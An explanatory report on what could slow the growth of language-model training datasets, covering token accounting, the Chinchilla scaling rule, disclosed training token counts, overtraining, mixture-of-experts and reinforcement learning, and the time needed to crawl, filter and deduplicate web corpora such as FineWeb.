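# What could slow the growth of AI training datasets: construction time, findable data and high-quality data

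## What training datasets are and why their growth matters

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which an AI model learns. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, the examples are mostly text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Training also takes computing power, or compute. In an update to its *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Under the usual rules for training such models, developers need more data as compute grows. If compute keeps growing this fast, will datasets keep up, and what could stop them?

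AI developers can buy chips and electricity, but most of the text they use was written by people for their own purposes, at a pace developers don't control. Three obstacles could slow the growth of training datasets. A large body of text takes time to collect and clean. Suitable text may be hard to find, or its owners may refuse permission to use it. And good text may run short while plenty of poor text remains.

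Three hypothetical archives of equal size illustrate what can slow the growth of a training dataset. The first holds a century of court records on paper. The developer knows about it and has permission to use it, but scanning and cleaning the pages will take a year. The second is on a regional newspaper's server, where no search engine indexes it, and nobody at the developer has heard of it. The third is a copy of an old web forum that anyone can download in an afternoon, but nine-tenths of it is spam. More scanners would shorten the wait for the court records but wouldn't help with the other two. Someone would have to find the newspaper archive and then, quite possibly, sign a contract to use it, and even a perfect filter would recover only a tenth of the forum's text.

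### Tokens, corpora and epochs

Developers measure text in tokens, the units that a language model reads. A token can be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that one token corresponds to about 0.8 words in large samples of English, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words. The exact count depends on the program that splits the text, though the common programs differ little. Tokens also work for languages that put no spaces between words and for computer code, which has no words in the ordinary sense.

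A training dataset, or corpus, is the body of text that a developer assembles for training. Measuring its size is complicated because developers often collect text they never use and use some text more than once. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its models together with all their data. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text and a mix of about 6 trillion drawn from it for the main stage of training. Part of the pool was never used for training, while documents that scored well for quality could enter the mix several times.

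Unique tokens count each token in the corpus once, while tokens seen in training include the repeats. One full pass over the corpus is an epoch, but training can go through some sources several times and others only in part. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but only 13% of the available code from the hosting site GitHub.

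Announcements tend to give the number of tokens processed in training, which can mislead readers about how fast the supply of text is growing. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a 2025 model on 25 trillion tokens, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that only a little over 3 trillion of these were unique tokens absent from the previous generation's data. Counting all 25 trillion as new text would overstate the increase about eightfold.

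Two more quantities describe a training run. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well. Chinchilla had 70 billion. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion but uses only 49 billion for any one token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each token requires a number of operations roughly proportional to the parameters in use, so compute rises with the size of the model and the number of tokens seen. Repeated text takes as much compute as new text, so a second epoch doubles the compute without adding any unique tokens.

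### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage uses its own kind of data.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses nearly all the tokens. The model learns to predict each token in an enormous corpus from the ones before it. DeepSeek's pretraining corpus holds more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. NVIDIA pretrained the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens, first 15 trillion chosen for diversity and breadth of subject, then 5 trillion chosen for quality. The open web is still the main source of pretraining text. Filtered web pages, together with synthetic text (text that a model has written or rewritten) based on the web, made up about half of NVIDIA's first portion and 38% of its second.

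Mid-training is a newer term, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. The paper uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that blends general text with more specialised material such as code, mathematics and worked instructions. Mid-training is much shorter than pretraining. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens for it, then another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model, to teach the model to handle long inputs. DeepSeek used mid-training to add "agentic" data, which is material about carrying out multi-step tasks with tools.

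Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate examples of a request and a good response. It may then learn a preference from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments follow the Olmo 3 procedure, reports 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. About 300,000 of the examples come from a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and about 7,000 come from a collection that volunteers wrote. Models now produce much of the rest. People still help create data for hard tasks. For example, NVIDIA worked with data vendors on research questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and then had other models work through them.

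The last part of post-training is usually reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises by trial and error. It practises in RL environments, each of which is a task with an automatic check of success, such as a programming problem with tests that a solution must pass. The model writes its own attempts instead of copying text supplied by the developer, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Barber and Denain write in Epoch AI's newsletter that these environments have become central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a press report from September 2025 that the AI developer Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

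A developer can have plenty of data for one stage of training and too little for another. Token counts measure pretraining data well, mid-training data fairly well and RL data hardly at all, since a model may train for weeks on a few thousand environments that contain very little text. Most measurements of dataset growth cover pretraining.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought's essay about how fast AI could improve itself, distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means too few examples of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopaedia articles or programming tasks of a given difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data covers the right skill, but the examples are poor. For instance, there may be a great deal of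 amateur mathematics but very few careful step-by-step solutions by experts. A shortage of coverage means the knowledge or skill is missing from the data altogether. A corpus might contain thousands of finished financial models in Excel but never show how an analyst builds one.

Quality is the hardest of these to define, and no measure of it is generally accepted. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI call one of two similarly sized datasets better if training on it produces a better-performing model. They would expect books to be better than YouTube comments, for example. The definition is sensible but awkward to use, because someone has to train a model on each dataset to find out which is better. In practice, developers rely on proxies, which can be wrong.

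NVIDIA's work on legal data suggests how much a model can gain from better coverage of a subject. The company took a small model already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, using a blend that included new legal datasets. These contained federal and Californian regulations, summaries of court decisions, and questions about contracts and terms of service. Average accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of more than 100 legal tests, rose from 64.6% to 74.7%, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. Such a large gain from a small addition suggests that the earlier general training had left a gap. But several of the datasets consist of questions much like those in the benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect practice with the format rather than knowledge of the law.

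Slow processing and undiscovered archives mostly limit the quantity of training data, while too much junk limits its quality. Loosening a filter lets more text through but lowers the average quality. Coverage is a separate matter, because a larger dataset does not necessarily include more subjects. A corpus could grow tenfold by adding more web pages similar to those it already has and still contain almost nothing about how to operate the machines in a particular factory.

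### Where the question came from

For a long time, few people worried about running out of text because training methods then did not need much of it. A scaling law changed this. Researchers find scaling laws by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting a curve to the results. They then use the curve to predict how far a model's error will fall as the model, the data or the compute grows.

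Such a law ties data to compute because a model makes errors partly from having too few parameters to capture the patterns in language, and partly from having seen too little text to learn them. Using extra compute to train a bigger model reduces only the first kind of error. If the amount of data stays the same, the second kind remains, and each further increase in model size reduces total error by less. The best use of growing compute is therefore to increase both model size and data.

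The Chinchilla paper of March 2022 examined how to split an increase in compute between model size and training data. Earlier scaling work had advised developers to put most of any new compute into size, and they had done so. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, and a later model with three times as many parameters was trained on 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in about equal proportion. They estimated that a model as large as GPT-3 should be trained on around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as GPT-3 was.

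Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this conclusion with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on most other tests too. They acknowledge that this was only one comparison at large scale. The runs behind the law made less than one full pass over their corpus, so the tokens it requires are, strictly, fresh ones, which matters a good deal for the supply of text. They also suspected that larger datasets would help only if the data was of high quality.

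A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, soon concluded in a post called "Chinchilla's wild implications" that training data would become the bottleneck. Epoch AI, which had already gathered the dataset sizes of more than 200 notable models, then tried to quantify this. In the autumn of 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, compared the growth of those datasets with estimates of the data stock, the total amount of data of a given kind that exists. They did this for images and language, with a separate estimate for high-quality text. Datasets were growing much faster than stocks. The researchers acknowledged that their projections unrealistically assumed no major advance in using data efficiently. They thought there were probably easy ways to use less data, because raw text had never been scarce before and nobody had had much reason to economise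 on it.

The blog post also relied on one formula from the Chinchilla paper, which Epoch AI later found to be a poor fit to the paper's own results. This affects the exact amounts of data more than the argument's overall conclusion, because two other methods in the same paper also gave data and model size nearly equal shares of any new compute.

The Chinchilla rule works out to roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, but recent commercial models use hundreds or even thousands, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Developers accept the extra cost of this practice, known as overtraining, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for its users. DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 110 times as many as GPT-3.

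## How much data a growing compute budget calls for

The amount of data a developer needs depends on how much compute it has, and the link starts with the cost of a single token. For each token, a model carries out about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how that parameter should change. Total training compute is therefore roughly

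C = 6ND

where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens seen in training. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 5.8 × 10²³ that Epoch AI lists for it.

The same budget could pay for a large model that reads little or a small one that reads a lot. To find the best split, the Chinchilla paper treats a model's error, L, as a sum of three parts:

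L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word of a document. The second part shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. At the best split, a little extra compute reduces the error equally whether the developer uses it for more parameters or more tokens. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every budget. Because compute depends on the product of N and D, each then grows as the square root of compute, so a budget four times as large doubles both.

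Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow in about equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the first formula gives D = √(20C/6), which Villalobos and colleagues use to turn forecasts of compute into forecasts of data. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that had gone into pretraining by the Chinchilla rule, the model would have had about 2 trillion parameters and been trained on about 41 trillion tokens.

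### Five years at the current pace

The compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If data needs grow with the square root of compute, developers would need about 2.24 times as much data each year. Over five years at that rate, compute would grow 3,125-fold and data 56-fold.

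The 90% confidence interval for compute growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, which implies a 32-fold to 88-fold increase in data over five years. If data had to grow as compute to the power of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the 56-fold increase would become 84-fold.

Datasets used to grow more slowly than this. Epoch AI's first database of dataset sizes included 79 language systems from 1990 to 2022, whose datasets grew by about 0.22 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.66-fold (10^0.22). At that rate, a corpus grows only 13-fold in five years, and a developer that began with the right amount of data would end up needing 4.4 times as much as it had. To avoid this shortfall, growth would have to accelerate to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year.

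A later estimate suggests that it already had. In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 large language models published between 2010 and 2024. The models' training datasets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48), or a factor of 2.4. Five years at the central rate would multiply a corpus by 79, more than the 56 that the square-root rule requires. Five years at the bottom of the interval would multiply it by only 22, which is too little.

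The two trends probably differ mostly because they cover different periods. Until about 2014, some notable language systems were trained on fewer than 200,000 words, while after 2016 nearly all used more than 100 million. A trend line that starts in 1990 averages the fast recent growth with two slow decades. The samples also differ, since the earlier one included notable language systems of every kind and the later one only large language models. The first study counted words and the second counted tokens, but this should hardly affect the growth rate. If a token is always about 0.8 words, switching units multiplies every dataset size by the same factor.

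Epoch AI has published a third figure, 3.7 times a year, alongside a table of models from 2010 to August 2025. Many of the early entries are small academic models trained on one or two million words, which may make the trend steeper than it would be for large models alone. The table also isn't consistent about units. It lists 1.5 trillion data points for the small version of Meta's Llama 2 and 2 trillion for the large one, although both were trained on 2 trillion tokens. The lower number is apparently in words. This discrepancy barely affects a trend that spans several orders of magnitude, but it could mislead anyone comparing individual models.

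### What developers have disclosed

Token counts from individual training runs offer a more direct check. The table below gives the tokens seen in training and, where possible, the number of unique tokens. Few developers publish enough to work out the unique count. Epoch AI's database is meant to record unique tokens, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which republishes the database.

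The figures for the most recent models come from the developers' own reports. Besides DeepSeek's, these are *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot; *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com; *Motif 3* (2026), from Motif Technologies; and *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the table gives the number of parameters used, called active parameters, in brackets.

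| Model | Date | Tokens seen (trillions) | Unique tokens (trillions) | Parameters (active) | Tokens per active parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.3 | not stated | 175B | 1.7 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 | under 1.4 | 70B | 20 | Epoch AI |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 1.4 | about 1.3 | 65B | 22 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2 | not stated | 70B | 29 | Epoch AI |
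| Skywork-13B | October 2023 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 13B | 245 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 | not stated | 70B | 214 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 15.6 | not stated | 405B | 39 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | not stated | 671B (37B) | 400 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | not stated | 235B (22B) | 1,640 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | not stated | 1T (32B) | 484 | *Kimi K2* |
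| JoyAI-LLM Flash | April 2026 | 20.7 | not stated | 48B (2.7B) | 7,700 | *JoyAI-LLM Flash* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | not stated | 1.6T (49B) | 673 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | not stated | 314B (13B) | 947 | *Motif 3* |
| K2-Horizon-32B | November 2026 | 22 | not stated | 32B | 688 | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon-375B | November 2026 | 15.1 | not stated | 375B (23B) | 657 | *K2-Horizon* |

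Training token counts grew quickly at first. Llama 3, which came less than four years after GPT-3, was trained on 50 times as many tokens, which is growth of about 2.7 times a year. From Llama 3 in April 2024 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026, the count grew only 2.2-fold, or about 1.5 times a year.

Compute also grew very little between these two models, so the slowdown may not mean that text is running short. By the 6ND formula, with active parameters for N, Llama 3-70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 9.7 × 10²⁴, about 1.5 times as much. Under the square-root rule, that increase would have called for only 1.24 times as much data. DeepSeek used considerably more because it trained its model on about three times as many tokens per active parameter as Llama 3-70B. On Epoch AI's trend, frontier compute would have grown about 25-fold over the same two years, so the comparison is weak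 evidence of what a laboratory does with that much extra compute.

The largest disclosed token counts date from the spring of 2025. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, and Meta gives about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, though that count includes image data. No later model in the table exceeds either. Villalobos and colleagues took 10 trillion tokens as typical of the largest datasets of 2024. Growth at their central rate would have brought this to 58 trillion by 2026, and growth at the bottom of their interval to 35 trillion. The largest disclosed counts are close to the lower figure.

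The leading closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish no token counts for their best models, so outsiders have to estimate them. One method is to estimate compute and work back to data. Villalobos and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, assuming that both followed the Chinchilla rule, and got about 13 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's dataset table lists 4.9 trillion data points for GPT-4. It lists 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in 2025. That would be nearly four times the largest disclosed count, but it too looks like an estimate, so it shouldn't count as a record.

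The compute estimates can be far off. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels each record by reliability. The best records should be right to within a factor of 3, the next to within a factor of 10, and the speculative ones to within a factor of 30. Under the square-root rule, a threefold error in compute becomes a 1.7-fold error in data, and a thirtyfold error becomes a 5.5-fold error.

Even the disclosed token counts measure slightly different things. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, compared with 250,000 for the larger models, so it splits the same text into more tokens. The team allowed it 40,000 tokens of input at a stage where the other models had 32,000. Four of the six models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, but the team did not have to find that much human writing, because about 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic.

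### Overtraining

Developers who overtrain a model to make it cheaper to run need more data for the same training compute. With r tokens per parameter and training compute C, they need D = √(rC/6) tokens. Raising r fivefold at the same compute therefore requires √5, or about 2.24, times as much data, the same increase that a year of fivefold compute growth would require at a fixed r.

Overtraining has become more extreme. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models whose parameters anyone can download. Recent models had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. If a developer's compute grew fivefold a year while its ratio grew 3.1-fold, its data would have to grow √(5 × 3.1)-fold, or 3.9-fold, a year. Over five years, its data would grow about 950-fold, compared with 56-fold if the ratio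 stayed constant.

I doubt

 that the ratio can keep rising this fast. DeepSeek's went from 400 to 673 tokens per active parameter in the 16 months between its V3 and V4 models, which is about 1.5 times a year. Overtraining also wastes more compute the larger the run is, and Villalobos and colleagues note that models close to the compute frontier tend to do less of it. Meta's models fit this pattern. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 saw 214 tokens per parameter, while the version with 405 billion parameters saw only 39, from a corpus of nearly the same size.

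### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the newer models in the table are mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has layers containing many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Each such layer in Motif 3, for instance, has 384 experts and uses eight per token. The compute needed per token depends only on the active parameters, meaning those used for that token, so the same compute budget covers many more tokens than it would for a dense model of the same total size.

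JoyAI-LLM Flash took roughly as much pretraining compute as GPT-3, between 3 and 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, but was trained on 69 times as many tokens. The Chinchilla rule would have put DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute into a dense model of about 280 billion parameters trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek used nearly six times as much data.

It isn't obvious how much data a sparse model should have, since Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from dense models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to its model card. The ratio would call for about 2 trillion tokens if only active parameters count and 56 trillion if all of them do.

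The K2-Horizon team trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with about a seventh as many active parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, so it reached a similar level with far less compute but the same amount of data. Other changes may explain part of this result, because the sparse model also had a new design for its attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. If the result holds more widely, sparse models reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance but not the text, and a developer that switches to them will run short of text sooner.

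### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, reduces the demand for pretraining text. The model writes its own attempts during RL, so compute spent on RL requires no additional pretraining text. If RL takes a share s of all training compute, the amount of data needed for pretraining is multiplied by √(1 − s).

Shifting compute to RL reduces the need for text less than proportionally, because that need grows with the square root of pretraining compute. Giving RL half of the compute cuts the need for text by 29%, and halving it would require giving RL three-quarters. If a developer went from no RL to an even split over five years, while its total compute grew fivefold each year, its pretraining data would still have to grow about 40-fold.

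There is little public evidence on how developers split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon team writes that pretraining accounts for most of the compute. Reinforcement learning for its largest model lasted 4.7 days, with separate copies of the model practising different skills in parallel, but we can't calculate its share of compute from the duration alone. Closed laboratories may well spend a larger share on reinforcement learning.

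### Whether compute will keep growing fivefold

All of these projections assume that compute keeps growing at its recent pace. Since 2018, that growth has come mostly from larger clusters of chips, with longer training runs and better hardware also contributing. Longer runs may soon stop adding to it. Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs stop lengthening and developers don't buy chips faster to compensate, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and data would need to grow 24-fold in five years.

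Spending on compute shows little sign of slowing. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance every year, so total compute may be growing sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. But some of that compute goes to serving users rather than training, and the split can change.

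Growth at this pace depends partly on the leading laboratories taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the laboratories may hold so large a share that their growth will depend more directly on chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, data would have to grow only 1.6-fold a year, or about 10-fold in five years. Even the slow trend of 1990 to 2022 would be enough.

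## The time needed to build a corpus from the web

A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year needs about 2.24 times as much data each year, and must prepare each larger corpus in the same way before training can start. The developer collects web pages, extracts their text, keeps the languages it wants, removes menus, advertisements, spam and duplicates, and then trains small models to test the quality of the result. The time this takes depends partly on machines, which a growing developer can buy, and partly on people and on experiments that must be run one after another.

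### From web pages to filtered text

Building a corpus from the web starts with crawling, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The time this takes depends on the number of pages and on how many requests each website will accept. More machines can crawl more sites at once, but they can't get around a site's limit on requests. Crawlers must also wait for new pages to be published. Many developers avoid the wait by using Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages that dates back to 2007 and held about 100 snapshots of the web by mid-2024.

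In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Hugging Face turned 96 of those snapshots into FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token English corpus, and documented each step. Common Crawl supplies both the original pages and a ready-made text version. Using the text version would have saved time, but it kept too many menus and other boilerplate, and a model trained on it did worse than one trained on text the team extracted from the original pages. Extraction takes a fair amount of computation, but each page can be processed separately, so doubling the number of machines halves the time.

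The same is true of the next two steps. A small classifier guesses the language of each page, and FineWeb kept only pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. Simple rules then remove adult sites, very repetitive pages and other obvious junk. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *daVinci-LLM* that such rules need no trained model and run efficiently on ordinary processors. After these steps FineWeb had about 36 trillion tokens.

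Choosing filtering rules can take longer than running them. Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse set of pages, and derived 16 candidate rules from the statistics that differed. They then trained models on the text that each rule let through, and kept three of the rules.

### Near-duplicates

Deduplication is harder to split among machines because it compares pages with one another. A billion pages form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, far too many to check one by one. Most developers use MinHash, which finds probable matches without comparing every pair.

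In FineWeb's version, the program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two documents, s, is the share of their combined sequences that occurs in both. A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The two documents' numbers match exactly when the sequence with the smallest number overall occurs in both. Each of the combined sequences is equally likely to be that sequence, so the probability of a match is s.

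One such number would be a poor guide, so the program repeats the procedure with 112 different hash functions and splits the results into 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. With r numbers in each of b groups, the probability is

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

If two documents have a similarity of 0.8, all eight values in a given group match with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The probability that none of the 14 groups matches is 0.83¹⁴, or about 0.08, so the program has a 92% chance of catching the pair. At a similarity of 0.5, the chance is 5%.

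RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, had a sharper cut-off because it used 450 groups of 20. This lowers the chance of a match at a similarity of 0.7 from 56% to 30% and raises it at 0.8 to over 99%, but it also means computing and storing 80 times as many numbers for each document. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash ran before a second program that looked for exact repeated passages, because MinHash is easier to scale and left the second program less text to search.

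Removing duplicate text is much faster on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used to train AI models. *SEDD* (2025) compares several programs that find duplicates with a method called MinHash, using a single machine with four GPUs. An existing GPU program took about 17 minutes to process 100 gigabytes of news articles, while the version for ordinary processors took around six hours.

Developers usually deduplicate last, after filters have made the corpus smaller. *FineWeb2* (2025), which built a corpus covering many languages, deduplicated first. This took more computing time, but each later test of a filter showed how the finished dataset would perform, because deduplication could no longer change the result.

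It isn't obvious how much text to compare when removing duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on the text with its duplicates. In an old snapshot they examined, the tenth of the text they had kept was worse than the nine-tenths they had removed. They got a better model by deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. This also saves time later, because a new snapshot doesn't have to be compared with all the old ones. However, copies of a page from different snapshots stay in the corpus, so the 20 trillion tokens include many repeats.

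### Classifiers, ablation runs and mixing

Many developers next use a classifier to pick out the better documents. They have a large model score a sample of pages, train a much smaller model to predict those scores, and then use the small model to rate the whole corpus. For FineWeb this took 6,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which describes open models built for Japanese, reports later rating all 24.5 billion FineWeb documents in about a day and a half on 128 GPUs, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours. Because each document is scored separately, ten times as many GPUs could have finished in under four hours.

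Ablation runs need much more compute. In these runs, a developer trains the same small model on different versions of the corpus and compares the scores. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models of 1.71 billion parameters, which took an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours, 13 times as many as the classifier. Each filter test used about 28 billion tokens, and some deduplication tests used 350 billion.

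FineWeb's builders trained each model on 64 GPUs, so the runs would have taken about 52 days one after another. With more GPUs, they could have trained many of the models at once, but not all of them, because they settled each stage before starting the next. Tests of later filters had to wait for the deduplication results. If no run depends on another, all of them can run at the same time, and the minimum total time is the length of the longest run. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), for example, took more than 20,000 GPU-hours altogether, which would occupy one eight-GPU machine for over three months, but no single run lasted more than two or three days.

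The last step is mixing, in which the developer decides how often training should draw on each source. Liu and colleagues tried 13 mixtures, training a model with 7.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of each. They chose new mixtures based on earlier results, so at least some of these runs had to happen one after another. For a later revision, they wanted to test five changes, which can be combined in 32 ways. They used a statistical design that needs only eight runs, all of which can happen at the same time. However, this design can't separate the effect of one change from the joint effect of certain others.

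By the 6ND formula, these 21 runs took about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, around 60% of the compute for pretraining the project's 8.6-billion-parameter model. The amount of testing varies widely among other recent projects. Qin and colleagues report more than 200 ablation runs for a model with 3 billion parameters. For the models in *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), which have under a billion parameters, choosing the data took 6,800 GPU-hours and training took 38,600, so data selection was about 15% of the total. The largest laboratories can't run their tests at anything like full scale, and probably use a much smaller share of their compute on them than LLM-jp-4 did.

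### What a delay does to growth

Suppose the corpus a developer needs grows by a factor of g every year, and each corpus is finished t years after the developer chose its size. By then it is too small by a factor of g^t. If g is 2.24 and the work takes nine months, the factor is 2.24^0.75, or about 1.8, and the developer has about 55% of the tokens it now needs.

If each corpus takes nine months to build, each will be too small by the same factor. This constant delay shifts the growth curve nine months later without changing its slope. The developer can also plan ahead by choosing a size that will be right when the corpus is ready. The corpus will then be too small only if the developer underestimated the size needed.

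Growth slows if each corpus takes longer to build than the last. Suppose each corpus is planned one year after the previous one but takes three months longer to build, so that corpora arrive 15 months apart. Growth then falls from 2.24-fold to about 1.9-fold a year (2.24^0.8). After five years, the corpus would be 25 times as large instead of 56 times.

Machine time could slow the growth of datasets, but only if the developer never bought more machines. If the corpus grew 2.24-fold a year, filtering that took three months this year would then take almost seven next year and 15 the year after. If the computing power used to clean the corpus grows fivefold a year, as it does for training, the time for such steps falls by more than half each year. Deduplication work could grow faster than the corpus, because a program that compares every pair of documents within a MinHash group would have about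 five times as many pairs to check each year. Fivefold growth in computing power would offset this, so the step would take no longer than before.

Tests of deduplication also have to grow. Penedo and colleagues simulated a 20-trillion-token corpus made of 100 identical snapshots and found that a random sample of a billion tokens would contain almost no repeats. A developer would therefore learn almost nothing about the corpus's duplicates from a small ablation run. To reveal the same amount of duplication, the sample has to grow in proportion to the corpus, which still grows more slowly than compute.

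Human work is a more likely cause of rising build times. Somebody has to find each source, check whether the developer may use it, and read samples to see what the filters did to it. The amount of this work depends more on the number of sources than on the number of tokens. If developers use the largest sources first, each extra trillion tokens will have to come from more sources and will therefore take more work.

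### Agaram 2.5B

Few developers publish a timetable of their data work, but a small project for Tamil did. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) describe how they trained two models from scratch. Kumaresan started collecting text in December 2025 and wrote the first code in May 2026, and the other two joined as volunteers in June. They trained the first model over the summer, were disappointed with how it conversed, and built a new corpus for a second model with 2.53 billion parameters. Pretraining on 50 billion tokens ran from 2 to 8 October, and the chat version was ready on 26 October. The training took 147.7 hours, and they write that building the corpus took more of the project's time than the training did.

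For the first model, they searched 178 datasets on Hugging Face and 136 on Kaggle, another site that hosts data, but found no large, clean collection of Tamil prose to add to the public web corpora. They turned to books, many of which existed only as scans. One text-recognition program would have needed weeks, so they ran four in parallel, and by the middle of June these had processed 625,048 pages from 4,438 files. Despite this work, text recognition supplied only about 2% of the tokens in the main training stage of the second model.

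The filters for this text took a lot of checking. One rule, which caused about half of all rejections, had looked safe because it rarely rejected text known to be clean. But when Kumaresan and a volunteer read 41 of the passages it had rejected, 37 were usable Tamil. Another filter dropped 1,462 scanned works because too little of their text was in Tamil script. Most were illustrated books, and 506 of them contained over 50,000 Tamil characters each. The filters also let through bad text, and of 60 passages they had accepted from one archive, 37 were unusable. The team then decided to always read what a filter removed before trusting it.

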